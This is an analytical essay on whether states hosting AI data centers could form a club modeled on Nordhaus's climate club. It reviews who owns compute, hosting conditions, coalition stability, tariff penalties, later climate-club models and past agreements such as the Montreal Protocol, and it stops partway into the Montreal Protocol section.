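# A climate-club model for states that host AI computing power

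## Why states that host AI data centers might need a club

A climate club is a group of countries that agree to cut their carbon emissions and penalize countries that stay outside. The economist William Nordhaus proposed one in *Climate Clubs* (2015) because every country gains when others cut emissions, and so has a reason to leave the cutting to them. Countries that host data centers for artificial intelligence may face a similar problem. A government that required safety inspections or regular reports would bear the burden of those rules while people everywhere shared the benefit, and the company could build in another country instead. In a club of host states, every member would set the same conditions and receive something that outsiders do not.

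### Who owns the computing power, and where it stands

Compute usually means the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Training is the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and argues that compute is by far the easiest for governments to control. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. Frontier models, the most capable of the day, need thousands of chips wired together in buildings that use a lot of electricity. An authority can find such a building, count the chips and keep people out.

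Most of this hardware is in the United States. As of May 2025, the research group Epoch AI counted about three-quarters of the world's AI-cluster performance there and 15 percent in China, with only marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), also gives the United States around 75 percent for 2025, and the whole European Union less than 5 percent. On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records of chip shipments, put the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. The United States acquired 78 percent of the compute that countries added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成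 加速拉大與中國差距*.

The figures for China are uncertain. Epoch's cluster count includes only the Chinese systems it could verify, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures as lower bounds. China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. It has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, 何 reports, but relies on weaker chips. None of these percentages measures frontier compute specifically, because much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top laboratories, as Epoch AI points out. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) describes the best guide to the very large sites, a list of more than 60 that were running or under construction in July 2026. Together these sites have the capacity of some 12 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. China has three of the top 60.

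All host states other than the United States and China together have roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute by the 2025 cluster count, or a little under a fifth by the customs measure. A club that neither country joined could cover no more than that share.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone has about a quarter. Yet most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A data center's operator, the owner of its chips and the developer of the model trained there may therefore be three different companies, so a host government that wants to know which models are being trained has to work out which company to ask.

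### What a host can require

A host state is a country that has frontier compute, usually foreign-owned, on its territory. Its main source of leverage is territorial jurisdiction, the recognized right of a state to make rules for conduct within its borders. A hosting condition is a safety or governance requirement that the host state uses this right to impose on a data center.

Sastry and colleagues discuss several possible measures, though they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. Cloud companies and developers could have to report how much compute they use for training. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips. Monitors could check what kind of work the chips are doing without seeing the confidential contents. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests minimum security standards for controlling entry to the building, screening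 staff and vetting incoming hardware. The proposal is for American regulators, who lack the jurisdiction over sites abroad that host states have.

Host governments may also have legal powers to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) presents this as a risk for the United States, but a host would need such powers to enforce an inspection rule. The scope of these powers varies by country, and Brookings has left mapping the differences to later papers.

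Other governments can also claim authority over the same data center. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own companies even when they operate abroad, so an American cloud company in Bahrain is subject to both Bahraini and American law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recounts that the United States applied this principle in the CLOUD Act of 2018, after it had trouble obtaining data that American providers had stored in foreign data centers. *Beyond Training* (2026) counts the chip vendor's nationality as another level of sovereignty over compute.

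A state can also have jurisdiction over a data center without fully controlling it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, makes this point about territorial claims. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how much territory and ownership can differ. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnamese territory accounts for four. A typical host of foreign data centers is more like Vietnam. If the host set a condition that a company's home government opposed, the company would face conflicting orders, and the host could not count on the company to follow the host's.

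### Why a host acting alone hesitates

A government that adds a condition may lose the project to one of the many others that want it. Brookings describes countries that offer abundant energy, quick permits and large subsidies to attract technology companies, and its *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that EU member states still compete with one another over where compute will be located. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, some developers are reportedly turning from Germany to Belgium because of the backlog for connections to the German grid. Climate economists call a similar kind of relocation leakage, which occurs when production moves to a country with weaker emission rules. However, the German example doesn't show that an inspection rule would drive projects away. Developers care about delay more than almost anything else, and a duty to file reports need not delay them.

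A host state's leverage depends largely on whether its data centers do training or inference. Inference runs better close to its users, so a host with a large market nearby has some leverage over it. Training, which the reporting proposals mostly focus on, can happen almost anywhere. Inference can also move more easily than the data center itself. *Beyond Training* documents how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers confine processing to chosen regions, which also lets customers keep it out of a particular host's region. A host could therefore keep the data center but lose some of the activity it meant to supervise.

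A host's bargaining position is weakest just before the company commits its money and strongest soon afterwards, because a finished data center is expensive to move. Brookings worries that hosts could use that fact against the United States in a diplomatic dispute. Companies can anticipate this shift and may ask for guarantees against new conditions before they build. But hosts have something to offer at the early stage too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments that can really shorten approval times have considerable freedom to shape the deal. A country with fast permits might therefore get modest conditions accepted on its own, without a club.

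A second reason to hesitate, which fast permits do not remove, is that much of the safety gain would go to other countries. Suppose a host pays for inspectors and guards who stop a thief from copying a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The losses that Brookings expects from such a theft are largely American: the company's intellectual property and the country's technological lead over China. If a condition prevented an accident with worldwide effects, the benefit would be spread across even more countries, and a small host would pay the full cost for a small share of the benefit.

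Most of the damage from a country's carbon emissions falls on other countries, and Nordhaus builds his argument for a climate club on that fact. The argument applies to AI safety only by analogy, and the share of the benefit that stays in the host state must vary with the rule. A rule that stops a data center from overloading the local grid mostly helps the host's own residents, so the host has enough reason to adopt it alone. The case for a club is strongest for reporting, inspection and security rules that mainly benefit people elsewhere.

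### Public goods, free-riding and clubs

A stable climate is a global public good, meaning that its providers cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Nordhaus defines free-riding as enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it. A government can tax everyone in its country to pay for a public good, but no one can tax countries in the same way, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Nordhaus calls this the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 peace treaty that established the sovereignty of states.

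*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds the same problem in AI. Even when everyone agrees that a safety measure would help, each actor has an incentive to free-ride on the others' investments in safety, and some cannot credibly promise to cooperate. A country might sign an agreement and secretly carry on through a classified program or a private company. This risk is one reason why people so often propose inspection as a condition.

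The theory of clubs is about groups that can shut the gate. The economist James Buchanan published an early analysis in 1965, on goods that lie between the purely private and the purely public: members share the cost and the use, and people who do not pay stay out. Nordhaus, who takes the idea from there to international agreements, describes a club as a voluntary group whose members benefit from sharing the cost of an activity with some of the character of a public good. His examples run from golf courses to military alliances. He gives four main conditions for success:

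1. There is a good of this kind to share.
2. The arrangement benefits each member, after the dues.
3. The club can exclude or penalize non-members at relatively low cost to its members.
4. Membership is stable, in the sense that no one wants to leave.

The world trading system is one of his examples. Members keep their own trade barriers low as their dues, and in return they get access to one another's markets.

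Host states could meet the first condition if safer AI development counts as the good. Whether they met the second would depend on how much the hosting condition cost and how many projects it drove elsewhere. More members would help, since a company that disliked the rule would have fewer places to go. But if the quickest and best-supplied locations stayed outside the club, companies could easily avoid the rule even if many states joined.

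Exclusion is the difficult part, because a host club cannot withhold a lower risk of catastrophe from countries that stay out, just as a climate club cannot withhold a cooler planet. Outsiders would enjoy the added safety and might also gain the data centers that members had lost. For climate clubs, Nordhaus proposes a tariff on imports from non-members, and he finds that without sanctions the only stable coalitions do very little. The tariff is an external penalty because the club imposes it through trade rather than through the climate itself. A host club would need a similar penalty or a member-only benefit.

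Both ideas already appear in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). States that take part in common standards could receive access to AI technology or computing resources. They could also restrict imports of AI from uncertified countries, much as governments close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that the UN's civil aviation body has not certified. The paper does not calculate which states would find these measures sufficient. Such a calculation would matter most for the club's stability, because a company could give any member a new reason to leave by offering it a large project on the understanding that it would drop the club's condition.

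### Hosts, chip suppliers and the American-led group

What a club can withhold depends on who is in it, and discussions of "compute coalitions" often run together groups with quite different powers.

A club of host countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, India and Finland, would control land, electricity, permits and local law. Its members could refuse a permit to a company that would not accept inspection, but they would have no advanced chips to withhold.

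A club of chip suppliers could exclude a country by declining to ship to it, so it would meet Nordhaus's third condition, on excluding non-members, far more easily than a club of hosts would. American companies provide the processors, and Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography machines that print the circuits, along with optics, wafers and memory. A supplier club could also attach rules to the chips that would apply even in countries that never agreed to them. Hosts might well see that as a further loss of control, even if they liked the rules.

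A group led by the United States would combine the two roles, because the country is both a leading supplier and the largest host. The United States also doesn't have the small host's problem, since a condition it set at home would cover about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and companies would struggle to find comparable capacity elsewhere. The existing group of this type is Pax Silica, an American initiative for secure supply chains in minerals, chips, compute and models, which had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a broader coalition of democracies whose members would fast-track approval of one another's investments, conduct joint safety research and adopt common standards for reporting incidents. Their main purpose is to keep the center of AI construction in the democratic world, and safety conditions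 are a secondary part of the proposal.

Countries can belong to more than one of these groups, but Washington may object. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that a country that signs the Pax Silica declaration cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organization, but the wording does not mention China and could cover a club of hosts. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings expects the United States to react even to a carefully framed effort by middle powers, possibly by placing conditions on licenses for advanced chips. Since the hosts' data centers run largely on those chips, a host club would probably need Washington to tolerate it, even if the United States did not join.

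### The missing model

Nordhaus tested his proposal with a numerical model in which countries decide whether to join. Searches of research papers and the web up to December 2026 found no equivalent model for countries that host AI computing power.

The closest existing work is *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which solves a game in which states propose an agreement on AI restraint, decide whether to take part and comply, and may restart development. The values and costs for each country are assumptions. The game leaves out repeated renewals and renegotiation, and it does not solve for governments and their domestic laboratories together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine why self-interest might lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about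 governing frontier AI* (2026) borrows the carbon market from climate economics, rather than the climate club. Companies would trade permits for frontier compute, under random audits and rising penalties.

A model of hosts would have to include the company's choice of site, because the threat to build elsewhere makes a lone host hesitate to impose conditions. For each host, the model would need to weigh the value of a project against the cost of the condition and the chance that the project leaves, then add the host's own share of the safety gain and the value of membership itself.

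## Nordhaus's climate club and the models that followed

The climate club is a useful starting point for a model of host states because Nordhaus also begins with a government that decides alone, then asks what membership would change. He uses a few lines of algebra to explain why countries cut their emissions so little, and a computer model of 15 regions to estimate how large a tariff would bring them into an agreement. Later economists have changed the trade model, the founders and the treatment of outsiders, and some of their models produce quite different clubs.

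### What a country does on its own

Nordhaus assumes that each government maximizes the welfare of its own country and gives no weight to anyone else's. In the simplest version, countries differ only in size. A country's welfare is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the damage it suffers from climate change:

W = θQ − αμ²θQ − γθE

Here Q is world output and θ is the country's share of it. μ is the fraction of its own emissions that the country eliminates, and α sets how expensive that is. Because μ is squared, each further cut costs more than the one before. E is world emissions, and γ is the global social cost of carbon, which is the damage one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. The country bears the fraction θ of that damage.

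Free-riding comes from the last term, which includes every country's emissions, although each country controls only its own. A government acting alone cuts emissions until eliminating the next ton would cost as much as the damage that ton would do at home, which is θγ. It therefore sets a carbon price equal to its country's share of world output times the global social cost of carbon. If the global cost is $25 a ton, a country with a tenth of the world economy sets a price of $2.50 a ton.

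To find the world average, Nordhaus weights each country's price by its size. The result is γ times the sum of the squared output shares, known as the Herfindahl index. Ten countries of equal size give an index of 10 percent, so their average carbon price would be a tenth of the efficient one. For the world's economies the index is about 12 percent, and a more detailed model with 12 regions gives an uncooperative price of 11 percent of the efficient level.

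Under this formula, if the harm from an AI accident also fell on countries in proportion to their output, a host with 1 percent of the world economy would spend at most one dollar to prevent a hundred dollars of harm.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Countries can do better by agreeing to consider the damage to one another as well as to themselves. Whether such an agreement lasts depends on two conditions. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to 1983 research on cartels. In the standard calculation, the members choose their emissions as if they were one country, while each outsider considers only its own interests.

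A small example with the same kind of costs shows the difficulty. Suppose each of ten identical countries gains 1 from every unit of emissions cut, wherever the cut takes place, and cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. In a coalition of four, each member counts the benefit to all four and cuts four units.

| Members in the coalition | Payoff to a member | Payoff to that member if it leaves |
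|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With four members, the coalition makes 16 units of cuts and the six outsiders add another 6, so every country gets a benefit of 22. Each member's cuts cost it 8. If one member leaves, the remaining three reduce their cuts to three units each and total cuts fall to 16, but the leaver's cost falls from 8 to 0.5, so its net benefit rises from 14 to 15.5. Each country would have a net benefit of 50 if all ten joined, compared with 9.5 if there were no agreement, but the gain from leaving is also largest when all ten are members.

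Nordhaus also finds that when countries are identical, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, regardless of the number of countries or the severity of the damage. Assuming that ties go to the smaller group, ten countries would form five pairs. Their carbon price would be twice the price without cooperation and a fifth of the efficient price. He calls this the small coalition paradox.

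According to Grabisch and colleagues, Scott Barrett, and Carlo Carraro with Domenico Siniscalco, established in the early 1990s that stable coalitions have only two or three members. Later work with quadratic costs and benefits allowed at most four. Coalitions of unlike countries can be larger, but mainly when they include countries that contribute little, which adds members without cutting emissions much.

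The result also depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. The table assumes that the other countries keep the agreement. If they dissolved it instead, a country that left the full coalition would drop from 50 to 9.5, so it would have a strong reason to stay. Some economists base stable worldwide agreements on that assumption. Nordhaus doubts that countries would carry out the threat, because they would be punishing themselves over the departure of what might be a very small contributor. Grabisch and colleagues find that a less drastic measure, imposing a cost on a country that leaves, can enlarge the stable coalition.

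Nordhaus uses a stricter test for his own proposal than internal and external stability. He counts a coalition as stable only if no group of countries, whether members, non-members or both, could gain by changing their membership status together. This stricter test matters for host states because two or three of them could easily negotiate with the same company.

### A penalty from outside the problem

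Nordhaus contrasts external penalties, such as the tariff, with internal ones, which use only choices within the climate problem. A country imposes an internal penalty when it stops cutting emissions because another country has stopped. His example of an external penalty is a duty that members of a whaling treaty put on related products from an uncooperative country. The duty has no direct connection with the decline of the whales, but it changes what the country loses by refusing to cooperate.

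The climate club would charge the same percentage tariff on everything that members import from non-members. Unlike most sanctions, a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. When Europe restricts trade with Russian energy companies, European consumers pay more for energy. With a modest tariff, foreign sellers who want to keep a large market lower their prices, which offsets part of the tariff. The importing country also collects the revenue, while the exporting country earns less. If the tariff is too high, the loss of trade outweighs this gain. Nordhaus takes the size of these effects from a separate trade model.

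Whether a tariff benefits the country that imposes it is open to dispute. An earlier draft of *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* cites the debate over President Trump's tariffs, in which economists could not agree on how to determine the effects. If the countries that impose a tariff lose from it, the club can still penalize non-members, but its members are harmed too.

Nordhaus also finds that a 2 percent tariff would cost an outsider roughly as much as its extra emissions would harm other countries. If the United States stayed out, it would emit about 800 million extra tons a year. Assuming each ton does $25 of damage worldwide, other countries would bear $16 billion of the damage a year, while the tariff would cost the United States $10 billion. Across all 15 regions in his model, the harm to others totals $124 billion a year and the tariff losses total $102 billion, counting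 what each region would lose as the only outsider.

Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to their carbon content. Nordhaus rejects such duties, partly because they are complicated but mainly because they do little to make countries join the club. American coal-fired power stations are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty on the carbon in its exports would barely affect those stations. Carbon duties are meant to protect domestic industry from competitors with weaker rules, while the uniform tariff is meant to change a government's decision about membership, so it needs to cover all of the country's trade. A host club would face the same choice between a charge on AI services from unregulated data centers and a broader penalty on the country that hosts them.

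The club also makes no side payments, or transfers that divide the gains among members. Suppose three countries divide a surplus of 300 by majority vote. An equal split gives each 100, but two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. Whatever the split, some pair can do better by proposing another. Nordhaus calls this stab-in-the-back instability, and thinks the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 suffered from it because governments had to divide a fixed quantity of emission permits. With a single carbon price, they have only one number to negotiate. He would exempt the poorest countries until they reached a middle income.

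### Would the United States join?

Nordhaus works through the United States' decision whether to join a club that requires a carbon price of $25, when all the other high-income countries have already joined. The amounts are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Stays out, no tariff | Joins, no tariff | Stays out, 4% tariff | Joins, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 |
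| Climate damage avoided | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Effect of tariffs | 0 | 0 | −15.6 | 36.7 |
| Total | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.6 | 35.5 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend another $11.6 billion by joining and avoid another $3.4 billion of damage at home, so it is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 4 percent tariff, it gains $44.1 billion by joining.

The tariff raises the United States' net gain from joining by $52.3 billion. About 70 percent of that increase comes from the tariffs it would levy on countries still outside the club, and this income shrinks as more countries join and disappears once all of them have. The rest is the $15.6 billion penalty that the United States avoids by joining, which alone exceeds the $8.2 billion cost of membership. Because the tariff income shrinks as the club grows, the club's survival depends more on the penalty exceeding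 that cost.

### Fifteen regions and forty-four regimes

To see which countries would join under different rules, Nordhaus built C-DICE, short for Coalition Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. It divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India, and covers a single period centered on 2011. Each region has its own output, emissions, trade and costs of cutting emissions. Nordhaus assumes for simplicity that climate damage is proportional to GDP, though other distributions hardly affect who joins.

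Fifteen regions can form 32,768 possible coalitions. The program starts from one of them, picks a random group of regions and switches each one's status, from member to outsider or the reverse. If the switch benefits the regions that made it, the program keeps the new coalition and tries again. It stops when no further switch succeeds or when the same coalitions keep recurring. Nordhaus ran as many as 50,000 rounds to check that a coalition was stable.

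Nordhaus tested 44 regimes, combining four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. In each, the required price equals the global social cost of carbon. No region joins at a zero tariff. Even when the program starts with a coalition of the countries that accepted binding limits under Kyoto, members leave until every country is acting alone.

Small tariffs change this result. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 percent or more is enough for full participation. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secures more than 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. The losses from restricted trade are small by comparison. In one regime, with a $50 carbon price, a 6 percent tariff and two regions outside the club, the club gains $228 billion a year and trade inefficiencies cost $0.7 billion.

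With a target carbon price of $100, the club fails at almost every tariff, because the cost of membership rises much faster than the carbon price while the tariff penalty stays the same. With a $25 target, a large country that would choose a price of $2.50 by itself has to raise it to $25; with a $100 target, it would choose $10 and has to raise it to $100. Because costs in the simple model are quadratic, this fourfold increase makes the net cost of joining sixteen times as large. Most regions prefer to pay the tariff, which then hurts them less because few members are left to levy it. At middling tariffs, the average world carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one.

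Some regions join much more readily than others. Canada is a member in 88 percent of the regimes with a tariff and the EU in 83 percent, compared with 53 percent for India and 45 percent for South Africa. A region is more likely to join if it can cut emissions cheaply, faces high climate damage or has a lot of foreign trade, and less likely if its economy is carbon-intensive. In six of the 44 regimes, the program never settles on one coalition because several medium-sized coalitions offer nearly the same gains and keep replacing one another.

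Nordhaus presents all this as an extended example, not a treaty proposal. The model covers only one period, and he leaves open whether a club could keep up with a carbon price that rises over time. He returned to that question with a multi-period model in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021), and concluded that tariff penalties together with rapid progress in low-carbon technology can achieve governments' climate objectives. Technology matters because it makes emission cuts cheaper, and their cost was why the $100 regimes failed. In a December 2020 discussion, printed in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Steps Toward International Climate Governance* (2021), he put the highest carbon price a club could support at between $100 and $200 a ton, depending on the tariff.

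A host club would face a comparable danger if it set an ambitious condition and backed it with a fixed penalty. With a weak penalty, the club might keep its members if companies could satisfy the rule with a quarterly report, but it could lose them all if the rule drove away large projects.

### When the damage has a threshold

C-DICE treats every ton of emissions as equally harmful. Nordhaus warns that a catastrophic threshold would raise different issues, but he did not model one. If damage became unlimited once world emissions passed a certain level, many different ways of dividing the cuts among countries could keep the world just below it. No single country might dare to leave, since its departure could bring on the disaster. But groups of countries could still enter and leave together, each hoping that others would make the necessary cuts.

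Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, have since modeled a related climate club. In their simulation, a tipping point that doubles climate damage becomes possible once warming passes 2°C, and its probability rises with the temperature. On balance, this threat raises world emissions. Members cut more when the threat appears, but their larger cuts also make it more tempting for countries to stay outside the club and benefit without cutting as much themselves. India leaves as soon as the world reaches 2°C, around 2046, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after the tipping event, which the simulation places in 2060.

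When the threshold for disaster is known, each government can see that its own withdrawal might be decisive, but when the threshold is uncertain, one country's withdrawal only makes disaster a little more likely. Host states seem closer to the second case, since nobody can say how much unregulated computing power would lead to an AI catastrophe. A growing fear of catastrophe might therefore not hold their club together.

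### How much larger models expect from a club

C-DICE represents trade with a simple formula for the gain or loss from each tariff. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) replaces this formula with a full trade model of 18 industries, in which wages, energy prices and supply chains respond to policy. The paper uses the model to compare the club with carbon border taxes, the duties on carbon content that Nordhaus had rejected.

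Border taxes achieve only 3.4 percent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price could, even when set at the best possible level in the model. A foreign firm has little reason to cut its emissions, because the tax depends on its industry's average emissions and not on its own. The tax also doesn't apply to goods that never cross a border. And as demand for fossil fuels falls in the taxing countries, energy gets cheaper in countries without a carbon tax, and they use more of it.

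A club founded by the EU alone achieves 33 percent of the ideal reduction in emissions, and other sets of founders achieve up to 68 percent. If the EU and the United States start the club, every country joins at carbon prices up to $53 a ton, and world emissions fall by 18.6 percent. With China as a third founder, every country still joins at prices up to $89, and emissions fall by 28 percent. Adding China helps because the club can then threaten to exclude outsiders from another large market.

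Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume the founders' commitment, so their figures show what a determined core could do but not whether it would form. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, asks which countries would choose to lead. The leaders form a first tier and set their own carbon price. All other countries form a second tier and must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. This rule gives leaders more reason to be ambitious, because each increase in their own price also leads to emissions cuts abroad.

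Three pairs are stable as a first tier: the EU with the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. Iverson regards the EU and the United States as the natural choice, because small transfers could make both them and the other candidates better off. The two would set a carbon price at about 60 percent of the global social cost of carbon, and the second tier would charge 43 percent of the leaders' price. World emission cuts would reach 32 percent of the efficient level, compared with 7 percent when all countries act alone and 9 percent when the same two leaders form an ordinary club that nobody else joins. If the leaders could not discipline each other, perhaps because the United States is too big to punish, the figure would fall to 16 percent.

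In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) looks for the combination of carbon tax, tariff and membership that would do the most for world welfare. The best club has a carbon tax of $110 a ton and a tariff of 50 percent, ten times the tariff that was nearly enough in Nordhaus's model at a carbon price of $50 a ton. It leaves out Russia and several other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. These fossil-fuel producers would lose heavily from a carbon tax and trade relatively little in other goods. A country can lose no more from tariffs than it gains from trade, so past a certain point, raising the tariff on ordinary goods achieves nothing. A tariff on oil and gas exports would hurt these producers far more, and Bourany finds that with such a tariff the club could include every country.

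In all these models, a penalty has to threaten something the outsider values more than its freedom from the rules. Their estimates of the necessary tariff and the attainable carbon price differ widely, partly because they assume different climate damage and different membership rules. A host club could not rely on the 4 or 5 percent from Nordhaus's examples and would need to know what each prospective member would lose. Bourany's oil producers are a warning here, because a Gulf state that hoped to replace oil income with data centers might gain a great deal from hosting and have comparatively little to fear from a general tariff.

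### Retaliation

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not answer the club's tariff with tariffs of their own. He admits that a uniform tariff would conflict with existing treaties, so he wants governments to amend international trade law to permit the penalty and prohibit retaliation. He also warns that the danger to the trading system is serious enough to rule out the idea unless the climate benefits are clear.

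Barrett, who spoke after him at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences event, expects outsiders to retaliate because the trading system is based on reciprocity. The risk is greatest for a small club, because its tariffs do limited harm to a large outsider that can do considerable harm in return. Members may then decide that the agreement is not worth a trade war.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let outsiders retaliate, and every country still joins their club at the carbon prices given above. The threat of a trade war is enough to make them join, so none breaks out. In Bourany's model, retaliation makes leaving more attractive when the carbon tax is high and the tariff is moderate. But it also makes a trade war more damaging for both sides, and a large enough club can use the threat of escalation to get the remaining countries to join.

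Barrett's own reply, from work with Astrid Dannenberg, is that linking trade to climate can succeed if countries gain less from free-riding than they would lose in a trade war. Under that condition, once a critical mass of countries has promised to tax outsiders, all the others prefer to join. A treaty can take effect only after that many have joined, so that no early member faces retaliation almost alone. The leaders in Iverson's model instead avoid retaliation by setting the second tier's carbon price just low enough that compliance costs outsiders less than a trade war.

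Apart from Iverson's concession, these replies rely on the club having a large share of world trade, which states that host a lot of computing power may not have. The United Arab Emirates, for example, might host many chips without being an important market for other countries' exports. Finland could not levy a penalty tariff by itself, because the EU sets tariffs for all its members. A tariff would be a plausible tool for a host club only if the EU or another large market took part.

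### Fairness and misuse

The trade economist Pinelopi Goldberg, a former chief economist of the World Bank, raised two other objections at the same event. Governments have often used tariffs for geopolitical ends, and it may be hard to keep a climate penalty separate from existing disputes with China. Tariffs would also fall heavily on countries such as Bangladesh, Egypt and Pakistan, some of which emit very little. Goldberg would start with an agreement among the largest emitters and let others join later, without a penalty for staying out. Her approach avoids the unfairness but removes the incentive to join that Nordhaus's club depends on.

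Other proposals keep the penalty but soften it for poor countries. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club whose goal is net-zero emissions. Developing countries below certain emission thresholds could join with a target date of 2055 and would face lower tariffs if they stayed out or fell behind. Only developed countries would have to subsidize breakthrough technologies. The largest emitters would get no concessions, whatever their income.

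Iverson responds to the charge that a tiered club is "neocolonial bullying", in which rich countries force poor ones to deal with a problem that the rich largely caused. He argues that any effective agreement needs some coercion, that the strongest economies are best placed to supply it, and that the second tier gains the most because it gets a large reduction in climate damage at a lower carbon price. This gain does not fully answer the charge, because the second tier has no part in choosing the terms. Among host states, the objection would be weaker if the hosts wrote the conditions themselves and stronger if a chip supplier did.

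### Rewards instead of penalties

Cai and colleagues compare penalties on outsiders with member-only benefits. In one version of their model, members receive "connection", a bundle of technology sharing, easier investment and lower tariffs that raises the benefits of production. In the other, outsiders lose a similar percentage. At a rate of 0.6 percent, both methods support coalitions of about the same size. Penalties produce larger emission cuts, but rewards leave the world as a whole richer.

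Rewards compare more favorably with penalties when the aim is to keep every country in the club, because the necessary penalty is higher than the necessary reward at every temperature. They compare better still if imposing penalties also hurts members. When members bear half of the losses they inflict on outsiders, the club shrinks and emissions rise. This matters for a host club whose members depend on the outsiders they would have to punish. However, the comparison assumes that membership creates the reward at no expense to anyone, and the result could change if members had to pay for it.

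Direct payments are one such reward, and some later work disputes Nordhaus's view that they destabilize a club. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, find that a club without transfers has at most three members. If members can pay individual outsiders, the club can grow to half of all countries, and everyone is better off. If outsiders can make payments too, an equilibrium exists in which every country takes part. *Side payments* also explores how a founding group could pay others to join one at a time. The disagreement comes from different bargaining rules. In Nordhaus's three-country example, any majority can reopen the division of the surplus, whereas a payment in return for a specific commitment leaves less to dispute.

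How large a club's founders must be depends on what they can offer. Simulations of 141 countries and blocs deciding whether to join give a rough guide. Each member must spend 1 percent of its GDP on emission cuts and gets better access to the other members' markets, a benefit that grows with the size of those members' economies. The EU or the United States can start a lasting club alone under some conditions, and either can attract China fairly easily if the trade benefit is large enough. China can start one alone only under exceptionally favorable conditions.

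The thirty countries most vulnerable to climate change have the strongest reason to start a club, but their markets are too small to attract most others. Even if they act together and the trade benefit is at the top of the tested range, they recruit only China. If members also promise to deepen their own cuts each time a new country joins, a benefit in the middle of the range is enough for every founding group in the simulations to end up with a club that covers about 80 percent of world emissions.

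## Climate clubs and trade penalties that governments have tried

No group of governments has adopted the uniform tariff that Nordhaus proposed, but three arrangements contain parts of his design. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bans trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The Climate Club, which the G7 initiated in 2022, has members and a program of work but no penalty. The European Union charges importers for the carbon dioxide released in making certain goods, and reduces the charge if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home.

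| | What members gain | What outsiders lose | What happened to membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the controlled chemicals, and aid for developing countries | That trade, unless they keep to the treaty's limits anyway | 163 states by 1997, 170 by 2000, and eventually every UN member |
| Climate Club | Shared policy work and advice on finance | Nothing | 36 members at its launch in 2023 |
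| EU carbon border charge | Exemption for countries linked to the EU's carbon market, and a deduction for others with a carbon price | A payment on a few carbon-intensive goods | No formal membership, but carbon-pricing schemes outside the EU rose from 32 in 2019 to 57 in August 2025 |

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, noted in a 1997 review that a given amount does the same damage wherever it escapes. A country that kept making CFCs would benefit from the protection other countries were paying for, and its factories could take over the customers of factories that had closed elsewhere.

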